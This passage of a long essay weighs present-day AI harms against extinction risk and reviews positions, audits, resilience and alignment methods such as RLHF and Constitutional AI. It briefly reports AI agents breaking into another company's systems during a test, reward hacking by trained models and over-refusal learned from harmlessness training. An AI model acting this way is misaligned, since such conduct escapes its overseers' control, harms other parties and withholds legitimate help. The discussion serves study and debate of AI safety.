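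Whittaker's argument is effective against waiting, but it has less force against someone who wants to act on both kinds of harm and merely spends more on preventing extinction. The people she wants to protect also have the least say over whether companies risk extinction.

A stronger version of the argument relies on rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) appeal to the view that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. An employer who uses a discriminatory hiring tool wrongs the applicants it rejects, and donating the money the tool saves to research on extinction risk wouldn't undo that wrong.

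This gives the companies that build and use such tools a duty to fix them, regardless of which risk is larger. A charity deciding where to send a grant hasn't violated anyone's rights, so the justice argument is less persuasive about how outside funders should divide their money.

### Remedies that people can check

Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis software from three companies in 2018 and found that it misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, and it misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

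The comparison suggests that publicity pushed the first three companies to improve, although it covers too few companies to prove this. The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?* reports the Amazon result, though it credits the audit to Gebru instead of Raji. According to the magazine, Amazon had been marketing the software to police departments when the story broke, and the company called the study misleading.

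Safety researchers can't yet check their work on extinction this way. Grossman makes a similar point about regulation, saying that societies already have "proven methods" for dealing with disruptive technology. Gebru wants governments to hold companies liable under existing laws.

An available remedy may go unused or fail to last. Gupta and Brown found that the popular SDXL image generator underrepresented women more than earlier versions did. More accurate face recognition also makes surveillance easier, so whether police should use it doesn't depend only on its error rate. Other remedies have little to do with AI research. For example, The Nation calls on governments to punish people who use AI to commit war crimes, and auditing Lavender's accuracy would not accomplish this.

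Researchers also risk choosing problems because they are easy to measure. A small harm with a reliable test can attract more work than a larger harm without one.

### Who sets the agenda

The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised argued that talk of an AI doomsday serves technology companies. It said that presenting AI as all-powerful encourages investment and an international race to build it, and weakens the case for regulating its present uses. The editorial also objected that executives and technologists dominated the discussion. It quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, as saying that open letters from industry leaders set limits on who counts as an expert.

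Critics repeated the same complaint in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction. An article in Prospect observed that journalists rarely examined such claims because they assumed the people who make the technology know best. Bender told the magazine that many kinds of expertise are needed to counter the companies' power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, also warned in the magazine that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology already in use.

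Gebru says AI companies tell the public that AI could bring utopia or apocalypse, depending on whether "the good guys" control it. A company that persuades people of this can present itself as the only safe guardian of the technology it is building. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused executives of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. In a later CNN interview, which Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports, she extended the criticism to governments. She said scenarios about autonomous machines and rivalry between states draw attention away from discrimination and the concentration of corporate power.

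Language can shift responsibility too. Gebru told The Markup that describing models as if they were human lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. Grossman reports testimony from Israeli officers who felt absolved of killing civilians because a machine had chosen the targets. People who say a model "decided" something may stop asking who built it and who chose to use it. But someone can believe that agents will seek power and still hold their developers liable for everything the agents do.

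The claim that companies profit from these warnings is plausible, but critics disagree about how. Gebru says companies want to regulate themselves. According to The Nation, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, instead accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain government rules, which could shut out smaller competitors. Both call what they describe regulatory capture. To find out who is right, one would have to check which laws each company supports and what those laws would cost it.

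Gebru's account of motives is also hard to test. She told Duran that companies had been warning of danger because of planned stock-market listings and defence contracts, and that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to list. If both listing and not listing count as signs of self-interest, neither can be evidence against her account.

Warnings of extinction can help AI companies even when the people giving them mean well. The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who hoped to slow AI gave its developers free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. The journalist Merchant (2026) also rejects the extinction claim in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, but thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. They disagree about how the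 warnings affect public attention, which researchers have tested separately.

### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that can do almost any intellectual task. They attribute the effort to seven related ideologies, whose initials form TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These range from hopes of enhancing the human body to the view that the far future should dominate present decisions. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney recommend the paper to anxious readers in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026).

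The argument is partly historical. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. An important link is Julian Huxley, a biologist who promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that people pursuing AGI share the eugenicists' ambition to create superior beings, and that their work harms marginalised people and concentrates power while they claim it benefits everyone. On this account, optimists who want to hurry towards AGI and pessimists who fear it belong to the same tradition. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna similarly call the two groups "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

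Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry. Gebru and Torres also argue that a system meant to do any task has no such specification, so nobody can say which tests would show that it is safe. They therefore want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes.

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, objected that earlier versions of the historical argument treat movements with very different politics as one. They also objected that the argument ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping technology will free people from work, illness and early death.

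Their objection has some force, since people within these movements disagree about whether to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants a worldwide ban on it, so he can hardly think it is inevitable. An idea's origins also don't show that it is false. The engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. Many people who fear extinction would accept that argument, because they also doubt that anyone can test a very general system well enough to trust it.

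### AlgorithmWatch's objections to the arithmetic

Loi and colleagues are less hostile to long-term thinking than Gebru and Torres are. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter. They object to the methods longtermists and effective altruists use to rank those risks, and to the money and influence behind those methods.

One objection is that people start to treat the arrival of AGI as given, so they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Another is that calculations about extinction look more exact than they are. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from expert opinion rather than from repeated trials, which can establish the odds of a coin toss. Multiplying even a 1% guess by an almost endless number of future lives gives a result that outweighs any present harm.

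Loi and colleagues also argue that such calculations only seem neutral. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but deaths are easier to put into a formula than dignity or justice, so the method favours harms that people can count. It may also favour simple causes over complicated ones. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, make countries less able to cooperate and leave them unable to handle an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as collapse through misaligned AI, but concede that it would take empirical research to show that longtermists systematically neglect such routes.

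As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety. The figure comes from a 2023 overview on the forum LessWrong. They also report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show how the fellow used that access.

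AlgorithmWatch proposes comparing risks systematically while giving affected people a say and protecting their rights. In practice, this includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigating the working conditions of the people who train them. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it also tested chatbots' safeguards against misinformation and found that they often failed to recognise regional candidates.

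Its criticism is convincing against calculations that rely on trillions of future lives, but much weaker against the case based only on people now alive. That case still depends on a judgement about probability, but refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that spends nothing on preventing extinction is acting as if extinction were very unlikely, or as if it could do very little to change the risk.

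Loi and colleagues also claim that focusing on extinction costs companies nothing, because either AI stays controllable and profitable or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. They overlook the cost of preventing extinction. In September 2026, as Grossman notes, leaders of AI companies called for a collective slowdown, which would delay their products.

### What a motive can settle

Many people who warn of extinction don't work for AI companies. Hinton left Google to speak more freely. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, said in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the end of humanity is "more likely than not" on the current path. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, compared the part of the industry that denies the danger to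 tobacco companies that lied about cancer. Companies that want to avoid regulation have a motive to dismiss the risk, just as others may have a motive to exaggerate it.

People who are independent of companies can still have interests of their own. Some academics depend on funders who care about extinction, and critics have books to sell and research institutes to support. Disqualifying people for their motives would exclude most of those in the debate.

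A company's self-interest is a reason to ignore its warnings about AI, but not a reason to lower your estimate of the danger. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as a company claims. If the company would issue the warning whether or not it was true, your estimate should stay at 5%. If a researcher then resigns to give the same warning, and you think such a resignation is three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%.

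To justify a lower estimate of the risk, critics need arguments about the technology itself. Bender and Hanna, for example, call the evidence for doom scenarios "thin" and perhaps nonexistent. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* replies that many left-wing critics treat questions about AI's abilities as settled because language models predict the next word. But knowing how a model produces text doesn't establish what it can do with a code terminal. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, David Futrelle points to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The break-in didn't show that agents could defeat humanity, but it makes it harder to claim there is no evidence.

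### How well anyone has measured present harms

Advocates of putting present harms first often say that their evidence is firmer, which is true of the skew in generated pictures but not of many of the most serious examples. Grossman cites a claim that the insurer UnitedHealth denied care using an AI model with a massive error rate. The rate, about 90%, is alleged in a lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower.

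The harm done by AI is also hard to separate from the harm its users would have done without it. An army without Lavender would still have chosen targets, perhaps more slowly or with different mistakes. To count the deaths AI caused, researchers would need to know how many people the army would have killed using its old methods. Hiring software poses the same problem, since human recruiters discriminate too.

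AlgorithmWatch would answer that a harm can matter even if nobody can reliably quantify it. That is reasonable, but it also applies to extinction. Someone who wants action on stereotypes before anyone has measured their effect on careers can't dismiss existential harm merely because its probability is uncertain.

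## The case against choosing between them

Some researchers refuse to rank everyday and existential harm, for different reasons. Some argue that smaller harms could build up to an existential catastrophe. Others look for rules that people worried about either kind of harm could support without settling their dispute. A more sceptical group would prepare society for disasters with known causes and drop the argument about superintelligence. Some philosophers would treat all work against harm from AI as one field. Someone who accepts one of these positions may have good reason to reject another.

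### How smaller harms could build up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive", because a superintelligence takes over in one abrupt event. She proposes an alternative, accumulative risk, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does little damage by itself.

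Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because governments watch them so closely. The collapse then happens in steps:

1. Attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts interrupt essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
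3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in the unfamiliar conditions.
5. Governments busy with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilisation collapses and never recovers.

The last step is the weakest, because humanity has recovered from all its past blackouts, crashes, riots and wars. Kasirzadeh raises this objection and replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. Connections also help with recovery, since regions that still have power can send food and engineers to those that don't.

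The account also depends on how quickly society repairs damage. Suppose AI systems do s units of damage each year, and society repairs a fraction r of whatever damage has built up. The total grows until repairs keep pace with new damage, at

D = s / r

With s = 2 and r = 20%, damage levels off at 10 units, no matter how long the harms continue. If r falls to 5%, it levels off at 40. A society that breaks down at 25 units would survive in the first case and collapse in the second, although AI does the same damage each year in both. Small harms therefore lead to collapse only if they become more frequent or more severe, or if they weaken the institutions that repair the damage, such as courts, newspapers and health services.

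This matters for deciding which everyday harms to work on. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Her scenario involves manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Fake news reports that destroy trust in elections could plausibly make a society less able to repair itself. Pictures that show engineers as men probably wouldn't have that effect, so the case against them still has to rest on the harm they do to women.

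An everyday harm can also make some other catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways this could happen without AI more capable than people. For example, social media algorithms that promote emotional posts help false claims about vaccines spread. Fewer people then trust health advice, so a later and deadlier pandemic would be harder to contain. Competition over AI could also raise tension between nuclear powers, and surveillance technology could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

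These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much risk each one adds. They also leave out most of the ways AI might reduce the same dangers, such as by speeding up vaccine research. Suppose the chance that a pandemic kills everyone is one in 10,000, and misinformation raises it by a tenth. The added risk is one in 100,000, or 82,000 expected deaths. That would justify a lot of work on misinformation, but it is a thousandth of the 82 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction caused by AI agents.

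### Losing influence without a disaster

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems can't run without people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70% of what the country buys. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

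If AI systems did most of the work, these reasons would weaken, even if no system ever sought power. A company that replaced its staff could undercut competitors that didn't. Wages might rise at first, then collapse as AI took over the remaining tasks. People would have less to spend, so companies would pay less attention to what they wanted. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby against limits.

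In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) charts the more severe outcome and concludes that much of the work to prevent it would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

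Culture could change in a similar way. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep it going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, which became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

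The economic argument is weakest where it assumes that governments would fail to redistribute income. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages drop from 60 to 30, and the owners of companies and machines receive the other 270. A tax of about 11% on that 270 would raise 30, enough to restore workers' old income, and voters would have a strong reason to demand it while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. People who lived on such payments would also have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed, so the argument is stronger for lost influence than for poverty.

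Gradual disempowerment differs from accumulative risk, though the two are easy to confuse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, attacks, lies and unfair treatment weaken society, so reducing them makes collapse less likely. Disempowerment could result even from products that work well and that people choose freely. A hiring tool can replace a recruiter whether or not it is biased. Making agents obey their owners wouldn't prevent disempowerment either, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

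Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts underestimate opposition. He reads them as saying that every feedback loop makes matters worse and that society moves towards catastrophe without serious resistance. In reality, people who expect to lose their jobs or their privacy organise against the cause. His complaint about emphasis is fair but overstated. Kasirzadeh includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would eventually push aside those who resisted. But they don't explain why resistance would fail in every country, which a permanent loss of control would require.

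Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before such AI exists, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank by making customers rush to withdraw their money. He therefore doesn't conclude that opposition will keep people safe. If his argument is right, a slow and quiet decline is less likely than the two accounts suggest, but violent conflict over AI is more likely.

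### Rules that both camps could support

People can agree on a law without agreeing on which catastrophe is likely. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called in 2019 for closer cooperation between researchers concerned with near-term and long-term problems. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) suggested basing this cooperation on what legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a parent may want a lower speed limit for safety, while a neighbour wants it to reduce noise. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) added that discussion would go better if people assessed a particular risk separately from the politics around it.

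In The Boston Globe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini gave a reason to expect such rules to exist. They argued that discrimination, surveillance and threats to civilisation all arise because companies profit from releasing AI that serves their own interests at everyone else's expense. But harms with the same cause can need different remedies. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company fix a discriminatory hiring tool, but it is less effective at preventing extinction, since no one could sue afterwards.

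People worried about discrimination and people worried about AI agents both have reason to support a law requiring AI companies to let outside examiners test their systems. The first group has seen face-analysis companies reduce their errors after a public audit, and the second doesn't want developers to judge their own models. Both would also want the examiners to have full access to the system and protection from being dismissed by the company.

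They would want different things from the audit itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous failures, while ethics researchers use audits that look for bias in a system and its social setting. A law would have to settle several practical differences:

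| | Audit for discrimination | Audit for dangerous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before sale, and again once real people are affected | Before the developer uses the model even internally |
| Systems covered | Thousands of ordinary products | The few most capable models |
| Publication | Full results, so that people who were harmed can act on them | Some results secret, so that attackers can't use them |
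| Response to failure | Repair and compensation | A halt to use, and perhaps to training |

A law could provide for both kinds of audit. Kasirzadeh proposes something similar for oversight in general, with separate bodies to monitor particular sectors and central control of the most advanced AI. The two camps could pass such a law together, but they would disagree again about which audits should come first when the agency set its budget. If one examiner could check a hiring tool in a month, and a frontier model took twenty examiners three months, each frontier audit would use the staff time of 60 hiring audits.

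### Preparing for disasters with known causes

Some computer scientists who reject the argument that superintelligence will cause human extinction still think governments badly neglect catastrophic risks. They see AI mainly as worsening existing dangers, such as engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on essential services. They would spend more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover.

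Pandemics are their best evidence of neglect. In 2019, shortly before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments have ignored most of expert panels' recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, partly because voters reward politicians more for disaster relief than for prevention.

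The case for this spending doesn't depend on the chance of extinction. At $2 per person, preparation would cost about $16 billion a year worldwide. If such a pandemic occurred once a century and cost 5% of a $100 trillion economy, the loss would average $50 billion a year. Halving that loss would save $25 billion a year, more than the preparation would cost, before counting any lives saved.

Resilience also works no matter where a threat comes from. Faster vaccine production helps whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker with AI. A chatbot's refusal to help design a virus gives no protection if the attacker can use a different model. In the model of accumulating damage, resilience speeds up repair, so people who take Kasirzadeh's scenario seriously also have reason to support resilience.

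The disagreement is over whether resilience is enough. Defences against known dangers would block some of the routes a hostile superintelligence might take, since it would still need computers, laboratories or people to act for it. But a capable opponent looks for a route that nobody has defended. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of such an opponent will want research on how to control it, even without a precedent. The set of known dangers also changes. A few years ago, the idea of an AI agent breaking into another company's computers was speculation, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in 2026.

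### Whether fixing human failings would be enough

Some critics go further and argue that work on superintelligence is unnecessary because people are the real danger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found versions of this in interviews and news articles and set the argument out in steps:

1. AI threatens human existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice or poor regulation.
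2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. There are already other good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations. They mainly object to the conclusion that society should therefore work on those limitations instead of takeover scenarios. Society can work on both at once, and it may need to study the scenarios to learn which limitations matter. For instance, a regulator has to know what a dangerous agent might do to tell whether a company is careless with its agents.

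They also doubt the argument's starting point. Researchers who don't know about one another could each publish a result that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. A defender could call this lack of coordination a human failing too, but if every technological accident counts as one, the argument is no longer useful for deciding what to fix.

Reducing human failings may also reduce the risk by less than people expect. Suppose fifty developers can build a dangerous system, and each has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

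1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If every developer became twice as careful, the chance would still be about 39%. Swoboda and colleagues also worry that people may not be able to overcome their limitations well enough. They point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, who helped develop the same technology, judge its dangers so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong. A safeguard that works even when people make mistakes, such as a reliable way to shut an agent down, would still be worth having.

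### One field or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think part of the problem is how researchers define their field. Most would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but many behave as if it meant preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical work and proposals for regulation. The definition influences which research gets funded and whom governments consult. If officials consult only "AI safety" experts, and the term excludes people who study discrimination, the advice they get may not cover it.

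The two philosophers therefore argue that each project should compete on its merits, whichever harm it addresses. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the research literature and found much safety work on practical problems with current systems. They also warned that tying AI safety to extinction could make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

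A broad definition won't satisfy everyone it is meant to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some questions about AI aren't mainly about reducing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people a system has already wronged. These questions are central for Gebru and Whittaker but would remain outside the field. People also define the harms differently. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, so the term wouldn't cover a future in which people lived comfortably but humanity had permanently lost control of its future.

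These positions conflict over whether to fund, for example, research on how to contain a superintelligence. Under the broad definition, this research is clearly AI safety and should get money if it would prevent more harm than competing work. Kasirzadeh would fund it but give equal attention to how social harms build up. People who favour resilience would turn it down because they don't accept the argument that it is necessary. Those who look for shared policies would have little to offer, since few people in the Ethics camp have their own reason to support it.

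Roytburg and Miller studied how separate the fields are by searching 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

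That is a strong separation, since randomly pairing the authors who worked in only one field would give about 51%. But the figure appears to leave out much of the network. About 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning their work matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' stayed within their field, and these percentages combine to give 83.1% if the calculation ignores every collaboration with a mixed author. The result therefore shows that specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, not that few people work across both. Keywords are also a crude measure, because a safety paper that only briefly discusses fairness can count as mixed.

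The claim that a few well-connected people hold the fields together is less convincing. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains linking safety authors to ethics authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network. There is better evidence of a divide in how many safety–ethics pairs were linked by chains of five or fewer steps, which was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. But co-authorship data leave out people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

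Roytburg and Miller propose bringing the fields closer through joint conferences and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Suppose one model resists 99% of attacks but has a 10-point gap in error rates between men and women, while another resists 90% and has a 2-point gap. Someone has to decide how strict the minimum standard for each measure should be or, if the test combines them into one score, how many points of unfairness are as bad as one more successful attack.

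## The case for everyday harms as preparation

Someone who cares only about extinction may still have a reason to stop chatbots from helping scammers. The argument is that work on everyday harms produces methods, trained staff and institutions that people will need once agents can do irreversible damage. If so, money spent on everyday harms also gives some protection against extinction, though how much depends heavily on which everyday harm it is spent on.

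### From a cleaning robot to a chatbot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made an influential early version of the argument. They thought that talk of superintelligence often made discussions of AI accidents needlessly speculative, so they described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
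- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It throws away someone's phone, because asking people about every object would take too long.
- It tries out a new mopping technique on an electrical socket.
- It uses habits on a factory floor that were safe only in an office.

The same faults would do far more damage in a system that ran a factory or a power grid, so Amodei and colleagues expected research on those faults to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

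One of their proposals, which bears directly on power-seeking, was to penalise an agent for getting into positions of influence, even if it never uses that influence. For example, a cleaning robot would be penalised for carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Influence is hard to measure, however. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent's possible actions determine what happens next. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent very little empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is very high, although it has changed almost nothing.

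*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into tests for simple agents moving around a grid. Two learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they were given, but still failed when that reward left out something the designers cared about.

Amodei and colleagues listed fairness and abuse as related topics that deserved their own research, and did not include stereotypes or harmful instructions among the five problems.

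In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic included everyday harms in their alignment research. They wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and their definition of "harmless" covers both avoiding discrimination and refusing to help build a bomb. They accepted that far more capable AI might pose a different kind of problem, but thought the models available then were the best place to start. They expected even failure to be useful, because it would identify the hardest problems and strengthen the case for caution about larger models.

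Askell and colleagues' simplest method was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers still doubted that prompts would be enough, since a model might only be imitating an honest assistant.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted practice that looked more like the future problem. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she proposed an exercise called sandwiching. Expert programmers first train a model to write short programs. People who can't program then try to train a model to do this equally well, perhaps with other models explaining the code to them, and researchers compare the results. The non-programmers stand in for future people who have to supervise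 systems more capable than themselves. Cotra hoped this would build practical know-how and expose serious failures while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

However, Cotra found work on stopping models from doing specific bad things "somewhat less exciting" as a way to reduce long-run risk. Anyone can recognise a racist slur, so preventing slurs gives little practice in judging answers that people don't understand. She also thought companies would do much of this work anyway, because customers won't pay for unreliable products. Her proposal therefore supports practising on current models, but only weakly supports concentrating on everyday harms.

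OpenAI has given a similar reason for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing increasingly capable models in stages. In 2023 it argued that this lets the company learn from real use and gives society time to adapt. But customers can only reveal the failures they encounter. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so developers also have to watch for failures inside their own companies.

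### How a model learns to refuse

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic trained an early assistant. Suppose a user asks for a letter that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. Harmlessness training then works as follows:

1. The model produces two answers. Answer A is the letter, and answer B declines and explains how to recognise such letters.
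2. A paid worker marks A as the more harmful answer.
3. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, trains on thousands of these choices and learns to score B above A.
4. The assistant answers many requests, and the preference model scores each answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores translate into probabilities. If B scores Δ points more than A, the predicted chance that a worker would prefer B is

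P = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 88%. If workers prefer B in nearly every such case, training widens the gap.

The assistant also has to learn when to help. Bai and colleagues' first dataset contained 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, since even a well-written scam letter is helpful to the person who asked for it. When training focused too heavily on harmlessness, an assistant could get an excellent score by saying "I can't answer that". The workers had also marked only the worse answers, so the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request.

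The preference model is also an imperfect copy of the workers' judgement. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train the assistant and the other to check its answers. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the assistant had started learning what that particular model scored highly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an extreme case at OpenAI, in which a model rewarded for positive sentiment ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt. The cleaning robot that covers up a mess has the same fault, since it earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

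Human comparisons are slow, and they reflect the views of whoever makes them. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data, and the company's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Later in 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces part of this work with written principles. The model drafts an answer to the scammer, criticises the draft using a principle such as not helping people commit crimes, and rewrites it. The developers train the assistant on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers in place of the workers, again using the principles, and the developers train the preference model on its choices.

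People still write the principles, and in the original version they still judged helpfulness. The method makes the standard easier for outsiders to read and criticise. But if the model misapplies a principle, it can repeat the mistake in every comparison, whereas twenty workers are less likely to all make the same one.

### Why stereotypes need other methods

Workers in harmlessness training compare answers two at a time, which is a poor way to find a stereotype. A worker who sees one picture of a male engineer and one of a female engineer has no reason to mark either as harmful, because a skew toward one gender appears only when someone counts hundreds of pictures. A worker can spot an insult in a single answer, so harmlessness training is better suited to abusive language than to unequal representation.

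Bai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their training made the assistant's language more positive about every racial and religious group they tested, but left its associations between gender and occupation very similar to those of the underlying model.

Developers can instead rebalance the training data. Suppose women appear in 100 of 1,000 pictures of engineers, and the developers want them in 30%. They could remove about 667 pictures of men, or give each picture of a woman more weight. The required weight w satisfies

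100w / (100w + 900) = 0.3

so each picture of a woman has to count about 3.9 times. The first option throws away two-thirds of the data, while the second makes the model rely heavily on the same 100 women. With text, developers can add copies of sentences in which they have swapped "he" and "she". This misses stereotypes that don't depend on pronouns, such as describing women as supportive and men as brilliant.

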